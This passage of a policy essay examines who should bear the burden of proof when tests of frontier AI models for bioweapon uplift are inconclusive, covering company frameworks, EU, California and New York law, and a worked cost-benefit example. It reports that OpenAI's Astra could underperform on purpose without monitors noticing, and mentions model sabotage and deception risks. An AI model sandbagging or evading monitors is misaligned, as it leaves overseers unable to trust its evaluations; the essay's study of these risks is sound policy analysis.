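1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59.

Real attempts are not independent, and filters or account bans may stop someone long before the tenth attempt. Still, the calculation shows why the refusal rate alone can't establish that the safeguards are sufficient. The UK AI Security Institute's tests, which supported the Critical rating, can't establish this either, because they came out about three months after the release and were run with the safeguards off.

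OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a further problem for any rule-out standard. When testers told Astra to do badly on purpose, it could do so without the company's monitors catching it. OpenAI found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions in general. But if a model can hide an ability, a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability. Under the 2025 framework, staff who face this problem are either to find a test that overcomes it or to assume a cautious upper limit for the model's true score.

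Anthropic had faced a related difficulty in February with a threshold on automated AI research. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold. But Anthropic (2026) explained on its policy page that it was getting harder to rule out confidently that a model had crossed it, and that doing so required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like." The company therefore published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, although its rules did not yet require an equivalent safety case.

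### Companies as judges of their own models

In each of these cases, the company that wrote the threshold also ran or commissioned the main tests, interpreted the results and stood to earn money from the release. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's mission, must also approve if the decision depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks. At OpenAI, company leaders, overseen by a board committee, can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the framework's latest version, considers it an improvement overall but criticizes its thin governance section and reliance on internal judgment.

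Anthropic must have its risk report reviewed externally only if the trust asks for a review, or if a model has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version of the report leaves out important information. The reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company. About once a year, a separate outside review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

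Much of what outsiders know about compliance comes from the companies. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The delay hardly matters, but weak testing can make a model look less capable than it is, and an outsider would have had trouble discovering that lapse. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, a few weeks before the Astra announcement. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

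The conflict of interest does not always favor a low rating. OpenAI gave its own model the most serious rating it had, and both companies accepted costs in 2025 that their own evidence did not clearly require. A company may want to avoid blame for a disaster, may benefit from a reputation for powerful models, or may hope for rules that smaller rivals can't afford. Because the incentives point in different directions, an outsider can't correct for them by assuming that every model is more dangerous than its developer admits.

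Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators are the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic largely agrees, writing in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which arguments are good enough.

### What the laws require

Existing laws give outsiders more information but leave most of the judging to developers.

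The EU's AI Act comes closest to placing a burden of persuasion on developers. A developer whose model exceeds the computing threshold may argue that the model does not pose systemic risk, but the European Commission must reject the argument if the developer fails to substantiate it. An inconclusive case therefore leaves the developer with extra legal duties, though the model is not banned.

Developers can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show they are meeting those duties. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to define levels of risk, allow a margin for uncertainty, and go ahead only if they find the risk acceptable. They also send a report on the model to the Commission's AI Office. They do not need the office's approval before release, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the law and, if necessary, order a model off the market.

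California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, is mainly a disclosure law. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also report serious incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow the framework or making a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

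SB 53 does not specify what should happen if a test is inconclusive, so that depends on the developer's framework. If the framework commits the company to apply safeguards whenever it can't rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold, California can hold it to that commitment. If the framework leaves the decision to the company's overall judgment, the state has much less to enforce. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes and explains the change.

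A company might break a voluntary promise without breaking the law, unless it also misled the public about the risk, so it matters which document it names as its legal framework. OpenAI names the Frontier Governance Framework and says its separate voluntary policy may go beyond what the law requires. The voluntary policy calls for a halt at Critical capability. The legal framework lists the same cyber capability as its third tier, but its table of tiers doesn't mention a halt. Anthropic also covers SB 53 in a separate document.

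The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that dropped the prohibition and brought it much closer to California's law. The law takes effect in January 2027. It creates a state office to oversee developers and requires them to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

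| | Who produces the evidence | Who judges it | If it is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer | The developer before release, with the Commission able to intervene | The model keeps its systemic-risk duties, and the developer must allow a safety margin |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | The developer, though the state can sue over broken commitments | The developer's own framework applies |
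| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | The developer, with a state office overseeing it | Largely as in California |

Federal officials have acted case by case, as with the export controls on Fable and Mythos in June 2026. The government made that decision instead of Anthropic, but the company had no published standard to meet.

### Amodei's proposals and Sacks's objection

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would require leading developers to assess their models' risks and allow outside testing. Evaluators would work inside the companies, and the government could block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under his proposal a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

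The evaluators would address part of the conflict of interest, because a company could no longer control all the evidence about its own model. The power to block training would go further by giving the government a decision that companies now make. Its effect would depend on whether the law required officials to show that a training run was dangerous or the company to show that it was safe. With the burden on them, officials would face the same difficulties as any critic who lacks a decisive trial. An inconclusive test could stop the run only if the burden fell on the company.

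The waiting period is aimed at AI that speeds up AI research, so it would not necessarily delay a model's release to the public. It would also be too short for a new laboratory trial like the one by Hong and colleagues. Evaluators could use the time to run computer tests and try to get around the safeguards.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture," according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). His suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a startup can. Legislators could reduce the problem by exempting small developers and choosing evaluators who don't depend on large developers for money. But the objection applies at least as strongly to the present system, in which Anthropic writes its own thresholds and its chief executive has a deciding say on whether a model has crossed them.

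## The four standards applied to one set of thresholds

In a hypothetical case, a company sorts its models into three levels. At the ordinary level, a model refuses plainly harmful requests and the company bans abusive accounts. At the novice level, the company also filters the model's answers, monitors more closely and protects the weights better, to guard against people with little training who want to make a known biological weapon. At the expert level, it also vets users and protects the weights against better-equipped thieves, to guard against trained teams who want to make a new weapon.

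Under the company's policy, a model reaches the novice level if it at least doubles a novice's chance of success. The newest model beats experts on written biology tests. In a laboratory trial, novices who had the model did no better than those who had only the internet. But the 95 percent interval for the ratio of their success rates extends up to 2.6, so the trial doesn't rule out a doubling. The novice-level safeguards would cost $150 million a year, mostly because the model would refuse some useful questions, and they would halve whatever risk the model adds.

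### Novices and known weapons

On the precautionary position, the company must switch the safeguards on unless it can show that the model doesn't double novices' success, and its trial was too small to show that. Google DeepMind acted on similarly incomplete evidence in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that it added safeguards to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model triggered an early warning alert for chemical and biological risk.

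Under the evidence-first position, the safeguards stay off. The model scored well on the written biology tests, but nobody has shown that it adds risk.

The cost-benefit position needs more numbers. Suppose that, without the model, novices have a 0.25 percent chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. If the model made them 2.6 times as likely to succeed and nothing else changed, the chance would rise to 0.65 percent, an increase of 0.4 percentage points. Suppose also that the decision-maker sees a 20 percent chance that the model has this effect, and otherwise expects none. The expected loss is then

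0.2 × 0.004 × $1 trillion = $800 million a year.

Safeguards that halve this loss are worth up to $400 million a year. They cost $150 million, so the company should switch them on.

On the de minimis position, the answer depends on the cut-off. The added risk is 0.2 × 0.4 percent, or 0.08 percent a year, which is 1 in 1,250. An official with a cut-off of 1 in 1,000 may ignore it, but one with a cut-off of one in a million may not. The second official still has to decide what to do, because a cut-off only identifies risks to leave out. (The first official's position is also a little odd. If the model does have the effect, the added risk is 1 in 250, so she is ignoring something that has a one in five chance of being four times too large to ignore.)

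A stricter regulator might consider the safeguards inadequate. If Wasil and colleagues' illustrative limit of 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons applies per year and per model, the model's risk is 80 times the limit without the safeguards and 40 times with them. The company would have to find better safeguards or keep the model off the market.

### Changing one input at a time

The table shows what happens to the safeguards when one fact or estimate changes. In the last column, the official ignores risks below 1 in 1,000 and uses cost-benefit analysis for the rest.

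| Change | Precautionary | Evidence-first | Cost-benefit | Cut-off of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | On | Off | On | Off |
| A larger trial excludes effects above 1.5-fold, and the chance of uplift falls to 2% | Off | Off | Off | Off |
| A new trial finds a large effect, and the chance of uplift rises to 90% | On | On | On | On |
| The decision-maker puts the chance of uplift at 30% | On | Off | On | On |
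| The decision-maker puts the chance of uplift at 5% | On | Off | Off | Off |
| The safeguards cost $500 million a year | On | Off | Off | Off |
| The disaster would cost $10 trillion | On | Off | On | Off |
| Novices' risk without the model is 0.025% a year | On | Off | Off | Off |

The positions all agree only when a trial gives a clear answer. Otherwise, the precautionary and evidence-first verdicts stay the same whatever the safeguards cost and however bad the disaster would be. The cost-benefit verdict changes in half of the rows, including one where the only difference is that the official is less worried. If the cut-off were one in a million, every verdict in the last column would match the cost-benefit one, because the official could ignore the risk only if the chance of uplift fell below 1 in 4,000.

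The last row shows a problem with the company's threshold, which refers only to a doubling of risk and so treats a doubled tiny risk the same as a doubled large one. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating added risk in absolute terms, since a 5 percent increase in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent increase in deaths from shark attacks.

An absolute threshold can also change the precautionary verdict without any new evidence. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, suggests a threshold for a model that gives an attacker a "substantial chance" of success, for instance more than 10 percent. The attacker would have a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. If 3 percent of novices succeed without AI, a 2.6-fold effect raises that to about 8 percent, so the trial is good evidence that the model is below this threshold.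 If 5 percent succeed without AI, the same effect gives 13 percent, and the question stays open. (A trial that uses harmless tasks covers only part of what an attacker would have to do, so even the first result would need a safety margin.)

### Experts and new weapons

The company also has to decide whether the model has reached the expert level. Since a comparable trial isn't feasible, a panel of specialists has read the model's plans and judged them weak. Suppose the decision-maker still sees a 10 percent chance that the model could replace a rare specialist, and that this ability would add 0.3 percentage points to the annual probability of a $10 trillion loss. The expected loss is $3 billion a year. The expert-level safeguards cost $1 billion a year and would halve that loss.

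Under the precautionary standard, the company would again switch them on, but this time it's hard to see what would ever let it switch them off. Karnofsky thinks it will probably never be possible to rule out completely that a model has a dangerous capability. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, a 2025 proposal, would require a project's technical teams to make a safety case to its board before passing each of several thresholds. It also accepts that watertight cases for very advanced models may be impossible before training, so a team that took both points literally would have to stop.

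Under the evidence-first position, the safeguards stay off, and almost nothing except an attack could demonstrate the added risk. Someone who accepts expert opinion as evidence, as Justice Powell did in the Benzene case, could be persuaded sooner, but this panel wasn't alarmed. So both verdicts depend almost entirely on the default, and better research would do little to reconcile the two sides.

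Cost-benefit analysis favors the safeguards, since they are worth $1.5 billion a year. It would not if the chance of replacing a specialist were below about 1 in 15. A second panel might lead the decision-maker to estimate that chance at 5 percent instead of 10, and nobody could show which estimate was better. At the novice level, a larger trial could settle a similar disagreement.

The added risk of the larger disaster is 0.03 percent a year, or about 1 in 3,300. An official with a cut-off of 1 in 1,000 may therefore ignore it, as she ignored the novice risk. But the two risks add up to 0.11 percent, which is above her cut-off, so she has to decide whether the cut-off applies to each level or to the whole model. Koessler and colleagues describe how American regulators of rocket launches replaced separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast with one limit of 100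 in a million for all three. The total hardly changed, because each separate limit had been low enough to leave room for the other two.

She might also want a lower cut-off for a worse disaster. A Dutch nuclear rule that Koessler and colleagues cite permits an annual probability of 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills 10 people and 1 in 10 million for one that kills 100, so the limit is 100 times stricter for ten times the harm. If she applied the same scaling to money, a cut-off of 1 in 1,000 for a $1 trillion loss would become 1 in 100,000 for a $10 trillion loss, and she could no longer ignore the expert-level risk. Keeping the expected loss constant would take only a tenfold reduction, to 1 in 10,000, but she still couldn't ignore that risk. Other industries offer little help in choosing the starting point, because their limits for an accident with 1,000 deaths range from 1 in a million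 to 1 in 100 billion a year.

### What each position requires

| | Who must produce evidence | What triggers safeguards | What lifts them | If the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precautionary | The developer | Failure to exclude a dangerous effect | Evidence that the effect is below a stated limit | Safeguards on |
| Evidence-first | Whoever wants the safeguards | Evidence of added risk | Loss of that evidence, for instance when a better study contradicts it | Safeguards off |
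| Cost-benefit | The decision-maker, who may need the developer's data | Expected benefit above cost | Expected benefit below cost | The best estimate decides |
| De minimis | Whoever says the risk is small enough to ignore | A risk above the cut-off, if another rule then favors safeguards | A risk below the cut-off | Depends on how sure the estimate must be |

### Rules that combine the positions

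A legislature could choose a different row of the table for each level. For example, it could make critics show added risk at the ordinary level, weigh costs and benefits at the novice level, and make the developer show safety at the expert level. European policy already varies the burden by product. According to EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*, consumers must usually show that a product is dangerous, except for medicines, pesticides and food additives. Officials acting on the precautionary principle may require a producer to prove that a product is not dangerous, but only case by case.

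The main weakness of a burden that grows with severity is that people can change it by arguing about how severe the risk is. A critic can describe a worse disaster, and a developer can say the model belongs one level down. A legislature could limit this by requiring some evidence before the burden changes, such as test results showing that the model outperforms specialists on relevant written tests. The boundaries would still be somewhat arbitrary because, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out, most risks vary continuously while thresholds are discrete. The developer of a model just below the expert level would face a much lighter burden than the developer of one just above it, although the two models might be equally dangerous.

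British safety law combines the standards more smoothly. Koessler and colleagues describe a framework that dates from a 1974 act and has two limits. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable. Between the limits, a company must reduce the risk until the cost of further measures would be "grossly disproportionate" to their benefits. Below the lower limit, the company doesn't have to do more. The framework therefore uses something like the precautionary position for the largest risks, the de minimis position for the smallest, and cost-benefit analysis tilted towards safety for those in between.

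Suppose the $1 trillion disaster in the invented model would kill 1 percent of the population. Each person's added risk of death is then 8 in a million a year, which lies between the limits British nuclear regulators use, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. If "grossly disproportionate" meant three times the benefit, the company would have to pay up to $1.2 billion a year for the novice-level safeguards, instead of $400 million. Critics call the framework vague and say it encourages excessive caution. A regulator could remove much of the vagueness by publishing the multiplier.

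Another way to combine the standards is to impose lighter duties before heavier ones, as Casper and colleagues do when they put reporting rules ahead of bans. The same order makes sense for safeguards. Suppose a narrow filter costs $50 million a year and removes 30 percent of the novice risk, while broader filters and monitoring cost another $100 million and remove another 20 percent. At a 20 percent chance of uplift, both parts are worth their cost. At 10 percent, the whole package still looks worthwhile, since it costs $150 million and prevents $200 million in expected losses. But the broader part costs $100 million and prevents only $80 million, so the company should use the narrow filter alone. The company would overlook this if it considered only whether to switch the whole novice level on or off.

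### Agreeing on the trigger in advance

Karnofsky uses the term "if-then commitment" for a rule of the form "if a model has this capability, these safeguards must be in place." (He discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic, which has adopted such rules.) He thinks even people who doubt that a dangerous capability will arrive soon could accept such a commitment, because they would expect it to require little more than the testing. Transformer noted that the idea closely resembles the policy blueprint Bommasani and colleagues wanted.

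Agreeing to write a blueprint is much easier than agreeing on its contents. Casper and colleagues call the steps Bommasani and colleagues proposed, including the blueprint, "unworkably vague." In the invented case, the two sides would have to agree on how large an effect matters and what to do if a trial can't exclude it. *Silent Revision* (2026), which studies undisclosed changes to developers' safety policies, classifies statements about what result counts as crossing a threshold separately from statements about what action a result obliges the company to take. A policy can define precisely what counts as crossing a threshold and still leave the response entirely to the company.

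Developers can also change a trigger once a model gets close to it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that companies should act as if they had written their commitments several years ago. Its example is an imagined 2020 promise to pause if AI appeared to behave deceptively, which the post says has now happened or nearly happened. Acting this way would make it harder to explain away an inconvenient result. But some old triggers turn out to be poor. In 2025, forecasters associated a fivefold rise in epidemic risk with a model passing a virology test. A model soon passed it, but a later panel's estimate showed no such rise. A company should be free to replace a bad trigger, provided it publishes the reason and keeps applying the old one until outsiders have had time to object.

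*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* recommends reviewing thresholds at least once a year, because they can become too loose as technology improves or too strict once a restricted item is freely available. The European Commission instead says that precautionary measures should last as long as the data remain inconclusive and the risk is considered too high to impose on society.

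An expiry date suits the novice level better than the expert level. Researchers could repeat the novice trial within a year or two, and the date would give supporters of the safeguards a reason to fund the repeat. At the expert level, a one-year rule would probably expire before anyone had learned much. The Commission's approach would avoid that, but if the data never became conclusive, officials could end the measure only by deciding that the risk was acceptable.

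### Lifting a safeguard after a new null result

Suppose the company switches on the novice-level safeguards, and a year later a second trial also finds no significant effect. On the precautionary position, the safeguards stay on unless the new interval excludes a doubling. On the evidence-first position, the company should never have had to switch them on, and another null result strengthens the case for removing them.

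For cost-benefit analysis, the answer depends on the trial's statistical power. If the trial had a 73 percent chance of detecting the uplift and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the null result lowers the chance of uplift from 20 percent to about 7 percent. The safeguards are then worth about $130 million a year, slightly less than they cost, so the company can remove them. If the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting the uplift, the estimate falls to about 14 percent and the safeguards are still worth nearly $290 million a year. Both trials have to use the current model without its filters. A year without an attack is much weaker evidence, because the safeguards may be the reason there was none.

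There is a fair argument against making the developer carry the whole burden of proof. The safeguards were applied although nobody had found the model dangerous. If they can be removed only with proof of safety, a temporary precaution may become permanent, and the biologists whose questions the model refuses have no formal way to object. The argument for putting the burden on the developer is that it wants the safeguards removed, controls access to the model and has the usage records.

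Published company policies have mostly left the burden with the developer. Anthropic's May 2025 policy, since replaced, let a model keep the lower safeguards only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. OpenAI's rule for relaxing safeguards after a rival's release has a similar effect, because the company must share information to validate its claim that it remains more protective than the rival (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025).

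The developer should probably have to produce the evidence in every case, but the duty to persuade should depend on whether the decision can be reversed. If the developer wants to loosen a filter on its own servers, it can restore the filter within days, so a null result from a well-powered trial should be enough unless someone gives a specific reason to keep the filter. If it wants to publish the weights, it should have to show that the effect is below the limit. The developer could also loosen the filter for vetted biologists first, which would recover much of the lost research while giving novices no extra help. In 2024 Anthropic planned to adjust safeguards for partners after checking how trustworthy they were and how beneficial their work was.

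The dispute would be easier to resolve if the company had stated in advance what result would lead it to lift the safeguards. For the novice level, it could require a trial whose 95 percent interval ends below 2. If the model makes no difference, a trial like Hong and colleagues' but with 1,000 people would probably meet that requirement. At the same cost per person, the trial would cost about $12 million, less than a tenth of the safeguards' annual cost.

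The company would have to register every trial beforehand and report them all. If a model really did double novices' success, each trial would have about a 2.5 percent chance of wrongly clearing the model, and the chance that at least one of ten trials would do so is about 22 percent. An outside body should also choose the tasks, since a company could otherwise pick ones where AI helps least.

Large trials are too slow to repeat for every model. Carnegie Endowment (2024) proposes "limit evals," the hardest relevant tests anyone could run in principle, such as having a model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. Researchers could then design cheaper tests so that a model that failed them would almost certainly fail the hard one. If a later model failed the cheaper tests, its developer could lift safeguards on it, as long as someone occasionally checked those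 tests against the hard one.

Karnofsky also describes an experiment that might give a longer-lasting answer, in which a human expert plays the part of a future AI model and advises novices by chat. If the novices still failed about as often as those without an expert, better advice alone probably wouldn't help, and the company would have a reason to relax the safeguards for more than one generation of models. The trial would need to be large enough, and its result wouldn't cover a model that could operate laboratory equipment or give better advice than the expert.
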